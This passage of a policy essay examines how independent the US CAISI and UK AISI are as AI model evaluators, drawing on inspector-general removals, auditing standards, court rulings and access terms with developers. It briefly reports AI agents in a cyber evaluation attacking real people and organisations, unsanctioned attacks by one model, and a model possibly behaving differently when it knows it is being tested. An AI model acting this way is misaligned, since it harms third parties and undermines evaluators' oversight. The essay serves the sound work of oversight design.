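Other rules cover succession, because a president may be more tempted to remove an IG if a friend can be installed as the replacement. Each presidentially appointed IG may name a "first assistant", who takes over automatically when the post becomes vacant. The president can choose someone else only after giving Congress 30 days' notice, and that person must have worked in an IG's office for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy. If a post stays empty for a long time without a nominee, the president must report to Congress.

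People in the field disagree about how independent an acting inspector general (IG) can be. An acting IG who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who decide who gets it. But some IGs and their staff told the Government Accountability Office that acting IGs have the same powers as permanent ones and are usually career employees who take independence seriously.

President Biden removed the Railroad Retirement Board's IG under the new rules in 2024. The rules set a procedure for removing an IG but place almost no limits on the president's reasons. A president could apparently comply by explaining in detail that an IG's reports were too critical and then waiting 30 days.

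### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of President Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed a large group of IGs in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off the IGs' access to buildings, devices and networks, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 removals, while the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* counts 17. Congress had not received the 30 days' notice or the case-specific reasons. The president told reporters that "some people thought that some were unfair" or were not doing their job.

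Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued in February, including those of the Defense, State, and Health and Human Services departments. They asked the court to declare the dismissals legally ineffective, stop the government from obstructing their work and award back pay. The government replied that the law did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before removing them, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*. The government also argued that the act itself intruded on the president's constitutional powers.

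On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington found it "obvious" that the president had violated the act, but she refused to reinstate the IGs. Such an order requires irreparable harm, and in her view losing 30 days of work did not qualify. Even if she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress the required notice and lawfully removed them a month later.

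Mark Greenblatt, a former chair of CIGIE and former IG of the Interior Department, welcomed the court's finding that the dismissals were illegal, though the ruling did not reinstate anyone. In *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs* (2025), he said the ruling confirmed what many had "long maintained".

The judge's reasoning makes sense for what the eight IGs had lost, but Congress did not require the notice mainly for their benefit. It gives legislators 30 days to question the president's reasons, hold a hearing or ask what the IG was investigating. Congress and the public lost that opportunity, and neither was a party to the case. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and 28 other Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting the IGs, but the court still had to ask whether the IGs themselves had suffered irreparable harm.

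The judge left open whether the IGs could claim back pay, and paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on presidential removals in *Trump v. Slaughter*. After that ruling, she ordered both sides in July 2026 to prepare for motions that could decide the case without a trial. The docket showed no appeal as of 22 July 2026. The plaintiffs may still win money, but by that date the president had nominated replacements for at least four of them.

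### CIGIE's money

CIGIE has no independent source of income. Its member offices provide most of its funding, and in many years Congress adds money for oversight.gov, the website that collects IGs' reports.

In September 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) declined to "apportion", or release, CIGIE's funds. Agencies generally cannot spend money that Congress has approved until OMB apportions it. CIGIE effectively shut down for more than a month. Its website and those it hosted for several IG offices went offline, so the public lost access to many reports and some online forms for reporting fraud. Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, wrote to OMB about the decision on 29 September. OMB made funding available in November.

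OMB also has a formal role in CIGIE, because the law makes its deputy director for management the council's executive chair. The published work of many IGs became harder to find without anyone having to interfere with an audit or change a report.

IGs have repeatedly asked Congress to fund all of CIGIE's operations directly, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might now reconsider the idea. Direct funding would make the council less dependent on its members, but it might not stop OMB from withholding money again, because Congress had already appropriated the money that OMB withheld in 2025. A House Republican bill reported in July 2026 would abolish the council.

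### Which protections held

Protection from abolition seems to have held best. After the State Department took over managing funds from the US Agency for International Development, the agency's inspector general's office kept working, and Congress funded it again for the 2026 fiscal year. The office's exact position is still uncertain, but the administration could not close it simply by moving the programmes it audited.

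In practice, the rule on removals only required notice, and the president made the removals without giving it. Back pay would impose a financial penalty for the violation, but public money would cover it. The budget rules also rely on notice in a sense, because they help Congress decide how much an inspector general should receive but don't require the Office of Management and Budget to release the money.

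The right to hire its own staff protects an office from politics only while its head wants to keep politics out. Some inspector general (IG) offices now have political appointees in management positions, a marked break with past practice, according to reporting cited by the Congressional Research Service. IG offices have also lost staff and money in cuts across the executive branch. The nonprofit Partnership for Public Service found that some of them issued far fewer reports than usual in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, although the drop alone does not show that anyone suppressed a finding.

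The GAGAS tests would miss much of this because they are based mainly on statutory text, which did not change in January 2025. On paper, the IGs' offices were as structurally independent after the email as before it. The 2024 revision of GAGAS came before the removals, and GAO's summary of its major changes lists none to the independence chapter. An evaluation office that copied the seven safeguards into law would therefore gain real protection for its existence and access, but very little for its head.

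### Could Congress protect the head more strongly?

The obvious improvement would be a fixed term, with removal only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. A fixed term alone does little to protect an IG whom the president can dismiss at any time. Almost no IGs have either protection. Only the IGs of the Postal Service and the Capitol Police serve fixed terms. Removing the Postal Service's IG also requires cause and the written agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of another commission.

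The Supreme Court has made such protection much harder to write into law. On 29 June 2026, it held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which many independent agencies had relied. The majority reasoned that because Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive power" in a president, all the power of the executive branch belongs to the president, and officers who use it must answer to the president through the threat of removal.

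The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) finds that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions without cause. The Supreme Court did not fully define executive power, but its examples included issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in federal court. An office that only tests AI models and publishes its findings does not do any of these things.

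Before *Slaughter*, a testing commission could have tried to use the Court's exception for expert commissions without substantial executive power. That exception came from *Humphrey's Executor*, and the majority in *Slaughter* declared that anything left of that precedent was "overruled", so a commission's lack of such power might no longer protect it.

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI office founded in 2023 would be very unlikely to qualify for protection on that ground.

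Congress may have a better chance of protecting "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. Older cases let Congress restrict the removal of some of these officers, and *Slaughter* did not explicitly address such restrictions. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that this protection fits the Court's view of the presidency. The president keeps control through the superior, whom the president can remove and who can override the inferior officer's decisions.

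This argument would help evaluators less than it seems to, because it justifies protecting an official from dismissal by relying on someone else's power to overrule the official's decisions. GAGAS treats that power as a threat to independence. A cabinet secretary could still rewrite the findings of an AI office whose head was protected from dismissal.

Congress could protect the office's head from dismissal by the president by putting the office in the legislative branch, like GAO. The president cannot dismiss GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A legislative office could therefore test models and report its findings, but it could not order a company to withhold a model.

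### The case for a removable checker

Some people who know the work well defend at-will removal. Eric Soskin, a former IG of the Transportation Department, supported the government against the eight IGs. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), he called at-will removal "the overwhelming default rule" under Article II and argued that none of the narrow exceptions applied.

Apart from the constitutional text, the argument for at-will removal is accountability. Voters can replace a president but cannot directly replace an IG who is lazy, partisan or bad at the job. A for-cause rule might protect such a person for years, since poor judgment is hard to prove and may not count as misconduct. IGs can also subpoena documents, and some of their offices have investigators who carry firearms and make arrests. It is reasonable to want an elected official to answer for how IGs and their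 staff use these powers.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenting justices in *Slaughter*, disputed the constitutional argument. She pointed out that no provision of the Constitution specifically addresses removal and that independent agencies go back to 1887. The accountability argument is also somewhat weaker for an evaluation office that cannot subpoena, arrest or regulate anyone. Such an office has influence mainly because people believe its findings, and they have less reason to believe them if its head can be dismissed at will.

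When a president can dismiss the head of an evaluation office, the office's good news may lose more credibility than its bad news, although people usually raise the concern about bad news. If the head announces that a politically favoured model is dangerous, readers have an extra reason to believe it, because the head has risked a job to say so. But if the head announces that the model is safe, or says nothing, readers cannot tell whether the tests found no danger or the head was afraid to report it. The official who keeps the power to dismiss the head is therefore also worse off, because the office's reassurances lose value even when they are true.

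This doesn't settle how much protection the head should have. A head whom nobody could remove might also lose the public's trust after a few bad reports. But the need for accountability is a much better reason to let someone replace a poor evaluator than to let them change a competent one's findings.

The Congressional Research Service drew a similar distinction in 2010 between an independent evaluator and an independent evaluation. A law might secure an independent evaluation by barring political appointees from revising the text. Such rules may also be more likely to survive a court challenge. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for how agencies do their work, and *Slaughter* did not change that. Congress could let a president choose the head of an AI office and still require the office to publish its results within three days, or to send them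 to Congress unaltered. If the results went to Congress, legislators would receive them even if the office's website went offline, as oversight.gov did in 2025.

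## The US center and the UK institute measured against these tests

As of July 2026, no statute set out CAISI's responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the center under a new name in June 2025, and a later secretary could presumably rename it again, move it or close it. All seven of GAO's safeguards require a statute, so the center formally meets none of them.

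### April to November 2026

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but reversed the decision within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account that it selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term, while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

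Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns after four days in the job, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

Both accounts may be true, since a department can change direction because the White House tells it to. Burns had also just left Anthropic, which was a respectable reason to hesitate, because it would create a familiarity threat, and perhaps a self-interest threat, in any test of an Anthropic model. But the usual safeguard is to keep the person out of those tests, and the department's public explanation did not mention a conflict of interest. Burns's tenure was shorter than the 30 days' notice the law requires before a president removes an inspector general.

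In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website that described the center's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, so the agreements may have continued.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary of the Journal's story, identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The center was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman replied that "numerous agencies" were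 contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not address the pause.

This directive conflicts with GAO's tests more plainly than anything else that happened to the center in 2026. One of the seven safeguards is a law that stops outsiders from interfering with an office's findings or with when and how it publishes them. Cairncross holds a White House post, so officials there were already deciding what the center could publish five months before the first news of a change in its reporting lines.

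Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, would also be the center's acting director. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had simply called Fall the "next Director". The department expected to name a successor within weeks.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the reasons behind the departures, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports. The letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) describes Fall's departure as a resignation but also cites reports that the White House "ousted" both directors. Axios confirmed that Fall resigned, but it is unclear whether anyone pushed Fall to do so.

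The center took its present name after the September order on the word "superintelligence". Around the same time, the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and work with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

On 8 November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who requested anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for the details, but the June directive makes the general account more plausible.

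The center still had no permanent director in November, and the center news that NIST listed in early December did not include an appointment. Raman therefore appears to be both the head of the center and the official who supervises that head. If so, nobody has the sole job of speaking for the center when its superiors dislike a finding.

### What the center still publishes

The Associated Press also reported that the center had "stopped publishing its research", but the center released at least two assessments in July, both of Chinese models.

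The first, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), came out on 17 July. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) at its release. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, but it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested.

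Six days later the center and UK AISI released a joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how far models could get towards exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the flaws on average. In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading US models reached step 28.5, although Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

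NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, a set of practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring uplift that is open for comment until February 2027. The center still publishes, but none of the items listed after June is an assessment of a US model. The July reports include US models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones.

This pattern seems to predate the June directive. Judging by their summaries, the model evaluations that NIST lists from the year before the directive concerned the Chinese company DeepSeek. The joint pre-deployment test on the list dates from when the center was the US AI Safety Institute. The directive may therefore have blocked reports that the center was about to publish, or formalised an existing reluctance. Nobody has publicly explained why the assessments of Chinese models went ahead. Officials may have meant the pause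 to cover only American models, or may have approved exceptions one at a time.

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complains in his letter, citing press reports, that the center's latest evaluations no longer include such findings. The published summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, safeguards and security, but not propaganda. Readers cannot tell whether the center left it out for scientific reasons or was instructed to.

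The July findings look sound. Not all of them were favorable to the United States, and a foreign institute put its name to one. The silence about American models is harder to interpret. An office that publishes its assessments of foreign models but withholds those of domestic ones misleads readers even if everything it publishes is true, because they learn which Chinese safeguards fail but not whether American ones do.

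### Executive Order 14409

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a second system for testing AI models, largely outside the center. It gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security secretaries 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The War secretary was to work through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Homeland Security secretary through the government's cybersecurity agency. The three secretaries also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order lists NIST's director among the officials they should consult, but does not mention the center.

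The same officials had to design the voluntary framework for early access. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model under development meets the definition of a covered model, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it next. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

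The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Tests for chemical and biological weapons therefore remain with the center, whose mission statement includes both.

The order is less clear than the Federation of American Scientists suggests about whether the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it. The three departments develop the benchmark together, and the order assigns "such a determination" to the director immediately after describing the threshold. This could mean only that the director decides where the threshold lies, in which case the order doesn't specify who judges a particular model. The federation's reading, that the director does both, is also plausible. Nobody outside the government has a role under either reading.

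Combining the two roles can be acceptable. GAO writes the auditing standards that its own auditors follow, but it consults the public before changing them and publishes the result, so critics can challenge the rules and point out when GAO doesn't follow them. The NSA's benchmark is secret, so the lack of outside review is a more serious problem than the combination of roles.

The federation's remedy would preserve the secrecy by having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centers have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

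Such a center would be well protected against pressure from companies, but less so against pressure from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already holds contracts with them. The federation counts the centers' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but an auditor might see them as a familiarity threat. The arrangement would still be better than no outside assessor, since a second group of experts would probably catch honest errors.

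Other weaknesses come from what the order leaves undecided. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing appropriations. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

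### A unit of the British government

UK AISI does not appear to have its own statute either. Governments have been able to rename it and, apparently, move it between departments, so its position within government does not protect it.

The institute's leaders have close ties to the people they serve. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director, according to Transformer. Leung's two roles give the institute's findings a quick route to the Prime Minister, but they also mean that one person oversees technical work and advises a politician on how to respond to the results. An adviser who has recommended a policy may find it awkward when the next test undermines the case for it, so under GAGAS this would at least be a threat to independence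 to assess and record.

In the past year, UK AISI has published much more about American models than the US center has. In May 2026 it released results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded on an average of 71.4% of the institute's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos, as Digital Today reported. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. In July the institute published its own comparison of two Chinese open-weight models, and in September it reported the unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra described earlier.

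The AI Security Institute has also disclosed a failure of its own. It reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against "real people and organisations". This disclosure makes the institute more credible when it reports that a test went well. It doesn't prove that ministers never hold anything back, but this incident was an obvious one to suppress.

UK AISI has not always been so open. It began testing in November 2023 but published no analysis of the trends across its tests until its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered two years of work. The institute also decided how much of the overall picture to publish.

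Transformer also notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that the US center found. This suggests that the UK institute contributes more to companies' safety work, but the documents show only what companies chose to credit. The US center may have found problems that it reported privately, or may have had fewer people to look for them.

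### One-eighth or one-sixth

Published comparisons of the two budgets seem to disagree. In November 2026 the Associated Press put the US center's budget at $10 million a year and the British institute's at about eight times that. In July, Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times the US center's funding.

The difference comes mostly from what each outlet counts as US funding. The Associated Press counted $10 million a year. Transformer added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, for a total of about $15 million for 2026.

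| | US funding counted | Ratio reported | UK budget this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, November 2026 | $10 million a year | One-eighth | About $80 million |
| Transformer, July 2026 | $15 million ($10 million plus half the loan) | Slightly more than one-sixth | A little under $90 million |

Both ratios are therefore consistent with a British budget between $80 million and $90 million. Rounding and changes in the exchange rate could easily explain the remaining gap. One-sixth is the better figure for comparing what the offices could spend in 2026, but one-eighth is better for comparing regular funding, because the loan covers only two years.

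IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the US center needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the AI Action Plan assigns it. IFP is arguing for a larger budget, but its figure falls within the range of what Britain already spends on its institute. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as the US center, according to Transformer.

An evaluator's budget affects its independence as well as its capacity. A small office has to choose which models to leave untested, and superiors who want to avoid an unwelcome result can prevent one by underfunding the office. At the US center, a few departures may be enough to end a line of research. ABC News reported that the center had already lost staff by November.

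### The tests applied to both offices

The table shows how both offices fare on the main structural tests. Abolition comes first because protection from closure seems to have been the inspectors general's most durable safeguard.

| Test | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from abolition | No statute sets out its responsibilities; the Commerce Secretary re-established it in 2025 | No statute of its own, apparently; ministers created and renamed it |
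| Removal of the head | The first director chosen in 2026 lasted four days; an acting director has served since July | An interim director took over in September 2025; no known rule requires reasons for a removal |
| Budget | About $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | About $80–90 million a year, with no known separate legal protection |
| Scope of the work | The administration assigns its tasks; a separate classified process covers advanced cyber capabilities | The government sets its remit; it has tested American and Chinese models |
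| Reporting and publication | Officials ordered a pause in June; assessments of Chinese models continued | Publishes named results for US models, by choice |
| Control of staff | The White House reportedly intervened in the choice of director | Part of the civil service, whose recruitment rules are in statute |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | No regulatory powers; relies on cooperation |

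Neither office would come close to qualifying as an external audit organisation that reports on its own government. But GAO's rules on internal audit units suggest that an office can be independent of an outside company even if it lacks protection from its own superiors. This lack of protection matters most when the government has a stake in the result.

NIST describes the US center as the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. On the same page, NIST also asks the center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and to help ensure US dominance of international standards. The center must therefore look for dangerous flaws in American models while helping American companies sell them. It is unclear which task would take priority if a serious flaw turned up a week before a large foreign sale. This conflict could affect the work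 even if nobody gave an improper order, because staff can see which results their superiors would welcome.

The British institute has a narrower job and faces a milder version of the same conflict. Most of the leading models it tests come from American or Chinese companies, so a harsh finding seldom embarrasses a British company. Some of its openness may be due more to this luck than to better institutional design.

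### The case for staying close to power

Independence can leave an office with little influence. In mid-2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The US center had apparently tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline. According to Transformer, the center's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among officials, business leaders and others with access to the president.

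Some people therefore welcome closer ties with the White House. They argue, ABC News reports, that contact with people close to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The British institute's example supports the claim about prominence. It has a senior official who advises the Prime Minister, works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators, and it seems to have more influence than its American counterpart. There is less support for the claim about money. By November, White House interest had not increased the center's $10 million in annual funding.

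The British example also suggests that influence doesn't require control over what an office publishes. Because the government published UK AISI's November letter to the Prime Minister, the public could judge the government's later actions against it. The reported American arrangement is informal, so there may be no record of what White House officials ask for or how the center responds. Even if officials never ask for a change, the center would find it hard to prove this later.

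A rule requiring contact between the White House and the center to be in writing would reduce the problem and add little burden. White House officials could receive every finding as soon as it was ready and comment on it, and the center would record their comments and any resulting changes. The Inspector General Act similarly lets an agency head comment on an inspector general's report but not alter it. The rule would make an altered finding easier to discover, though it would not protect the center's head from dismissal.

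Secrecy is easier to justify than informal reporting. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network might help criminals do the same, and publishing a classified test may reveal which software flaws the government knows about. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, allowed for some secrecy in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported its work alongside the center, but he also asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", partly because outside researchers build on it and partly because the center uses its reports to warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

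The Kimi K3 study, released in July, gave average results for the most capable US models on two hacking tests without explaining how to repeat the attacks. UK AISI had already published success rates for GPT-5.5 and Mythos by name. Since officials were willing to release the averages, it is hard to argue that a success rate for a named American model is too dangerous to publish. It is much easier to justify withholding the attack itself or the test questions.

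The June pause might also have been reasonable as a short measure. Agencies were deciding what to classify, and a public report could have revealed something they were about to make secret. But the officials finished the voluntary framework in August, and in November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing. A pause with a published end date and a list of delayed reports would have been easier to distinguish from suppression.

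### Law or custom in Britain

The UK institute's openness depends mostly on custom. It tests models, publishes selected results and writes to ministers because successive governments have let it, and a minister could apparently end any of these practices without asking Parliament.

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires civil servants in general to be selected on merit through fair and open competition, and it provides for a code that asks them to be objective and impartial. This should make it harder for a minister to staff the UK institute with allies. The Act does little to protect findings that the minister doesn't want published, since civil servants work for the government of the day and normally need its agreement to publish.

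Custom can still matter a good deal. The institute has had two names, and it has survived changes of prime minister and governing party and what looks like a move between departments. It has published results for earlier models, so if a minister blocked a report, people outside the government would notice and the minister would have to explain the gap. The more the institute publishes, the easier such a gap is to notice.

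The same reasoning would have applied to the US center in the spring of 2026. It too had published by custom, with regular reports on DeepSeek and others. A senator and a member of the House noticed when officials ordered the pause, but their letters had no binding force. NIST's earlier agreements for access to Anthropic and OpenAI models did not provide for public transparency about the results, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so nobody could cite a broken promise.

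The British custom has probably not yet faced a comparable test. There is no publicly known case in which UK AISI wanted to publish a finding that its own government had a strong reason to suppress. Such a case might arise if the institute found a serious flaw in a model from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, or a flaw in a model that British departments had already bought and were using.

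## Dependence on the companies being tested

UK AISI needs Google's consent to test a Google DeepMind model before its release. A British law that guaranteed the institute's budget, protected its head and kept ministers away from its reports would not change this. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides which model the evaluators see, when testing starts, how long it lasts and which tools they get. The agreement may also give the developer a say in what the evaluators publish.

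*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over what to test and how ("design authority") from control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs ("infrastructure authority"). It examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes. In these cases, design authority without infrastructure authority gave evaluators partial independence at most. For example, in a 2025 exercise Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model.

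This result follows partly from the definition, since Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as fully independent only if the evaluators can repeat and sustain it. The twelve projects were also the ones with enough documentation to study, so they may not be typical. But the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to rich countries too. UK AISI has its own money and staff, yet to test an unreleased model it depends on the developer, much as Kenya depended on others. An office that will need the company's next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even if nobody at the company asks it to, and in GAGAS terms this is a threat of undue influence.

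Open-weight models are the exception to this dependence. CAISI did not need permission to test GLM-5.2, and no access agreement limited what it could publish about the model. This may be one more reason its recent public assessments have been of Chinese models.

### What each kind of access can support

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model itself into three levels. With "black-box" access, evaluators send requests and read the outputs. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and often the ability to train it further on the evaluators' own data. "White-box" access gives evaluators access to all the internal workings. Evaluators may also get documents and interviews, which can matter as much as access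 to the model.

| Access | What evaluators can do with it | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send requests with the safeguards on | What the product gives users who ask in the ways tested |
| Version without safeguards | Send the same requests without refusals or filters | A minimum for what the model can do, and how much the safeguards hold back |
| Visible reasoning | Read the steps the model writes before its answer | Whether a failure looks like inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance |
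| Weights, or equivalent access | Inspect, alter and retrain the model | The best available grounds for saying that an ability or hidden behaviour is absent |
| Internal documents | Compare results with the company's own tests, training data and filter settings | Whether the company's claims match its records |
| Staff | Ask how people made decisions and ran tests | How the company's safety procedures work in practice |

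Developers can provide most of what the "weights" row lists without handing over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or they can visit the company.

Limited access weakens reassuring findings much more than alarming ones. If a model writes a working exploit through the ordinary interface, evaluators have shown that it can write exploits, and deeper access would not change that. If it fails a thousand times, they know only that those attempts failed, because black-box testing can't cover the enormous range of possible requests. Such testing has also been unreliable for finding hidden backdoors and ways around safeguards, according to Charnock and colleagues.

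A model's failures may also reflect the evaluators' technique. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform at its best, for instance by rewording prompts or reducing refusals. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that without effective elicitation, evaluators risk "significantly misestimating" a model's ability. They usually underestimate it if they try too little, but they can also overestimate it by tuning their method too closely to the test.

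Elicitation takes time. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build special tools or rerun failed tests, so they tend to find only obvious problems. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The American executive order's maximum of 30 days, or about 21 working days, is close to the European minimum.

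### The terms the two offices have had

Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The agreements with the US center are only a partial exception.

The most informative public account is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release of 5 May 2026 about new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can test their models before and after release, including in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft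 and xAI* identifies these as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

NIST reports that developers "frequently" give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is better access than the public gets, and it allows serious tests of weapons knowledge. But the release does not identify the cases in which developers did not provide such models. It also includes no minimum testing period and no rule about who decides what the center may publish. For any of the 40 evaluations, an outsider who knew only that the center had tested the model could not tell how much the test could have found.

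The clearest figure for UK AISI's access time concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic's own documentation, report that UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with the model, at most about a quarter of the European minimum. Apollo was concerned that the model's low rates of deception might be partly due to its awareness that it was being tested. More time and the full records of Anthropic's internal tests might have helped settle this.

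Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the short deadline, because readers who know about it can give the results less weight. The deadline figure is more than a year old, and the institute may now get more time.

Developers sometimes offer an assurance in place of documents. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful because a company would be taking a risk by lying in it. But GAO's *Requirements* treats evidence from an audited body's management as generally less reliable than evidence from a knowledgeable and unbiased third party. It also tells auditors who rely on officials' information to find out how the officials checked it. METR could have done that with the test transcripts, but a statement of one or two sentences gave it little means of doing so.

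### How auditors handle a scope limitation

Auditors call a constraint on their work, such as refused access or an excessive delay, a scope limitation. Under GAO's *Report Content*, they should report any significant scope limitation. If readers might think the audit covered more than it did, auditors should state what was outside its scope. They should describe significant limitations both in the methods section and next to the findings they affect.

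The limitation also affects what auditors may conclude. If the evidence is insufficient, they should not use it to support a finding at all. GAO gives them four ways to deal with weak evidence:

- look for independent evidence that corroborates it;
- narrow the question so that they no longer need it;
- word the conclusion so that the evidence does support it, and describe the limits;
- consider reporting the limitation as a finding in its own right.

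GAO's *Use and Application of GAGAS*, from an earlier edition of the standards, also had auditors qualify their claim to have followed the standards when restricted access affected the work.

AI evaluators have reached similar rules without borrowing them from auditors. In its guide, the International Network tells evaluators to specify what a test covers and acknowledge what it leaves out. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED advises that reports should allow a clear assessment of an evaluation's "quality and limits".

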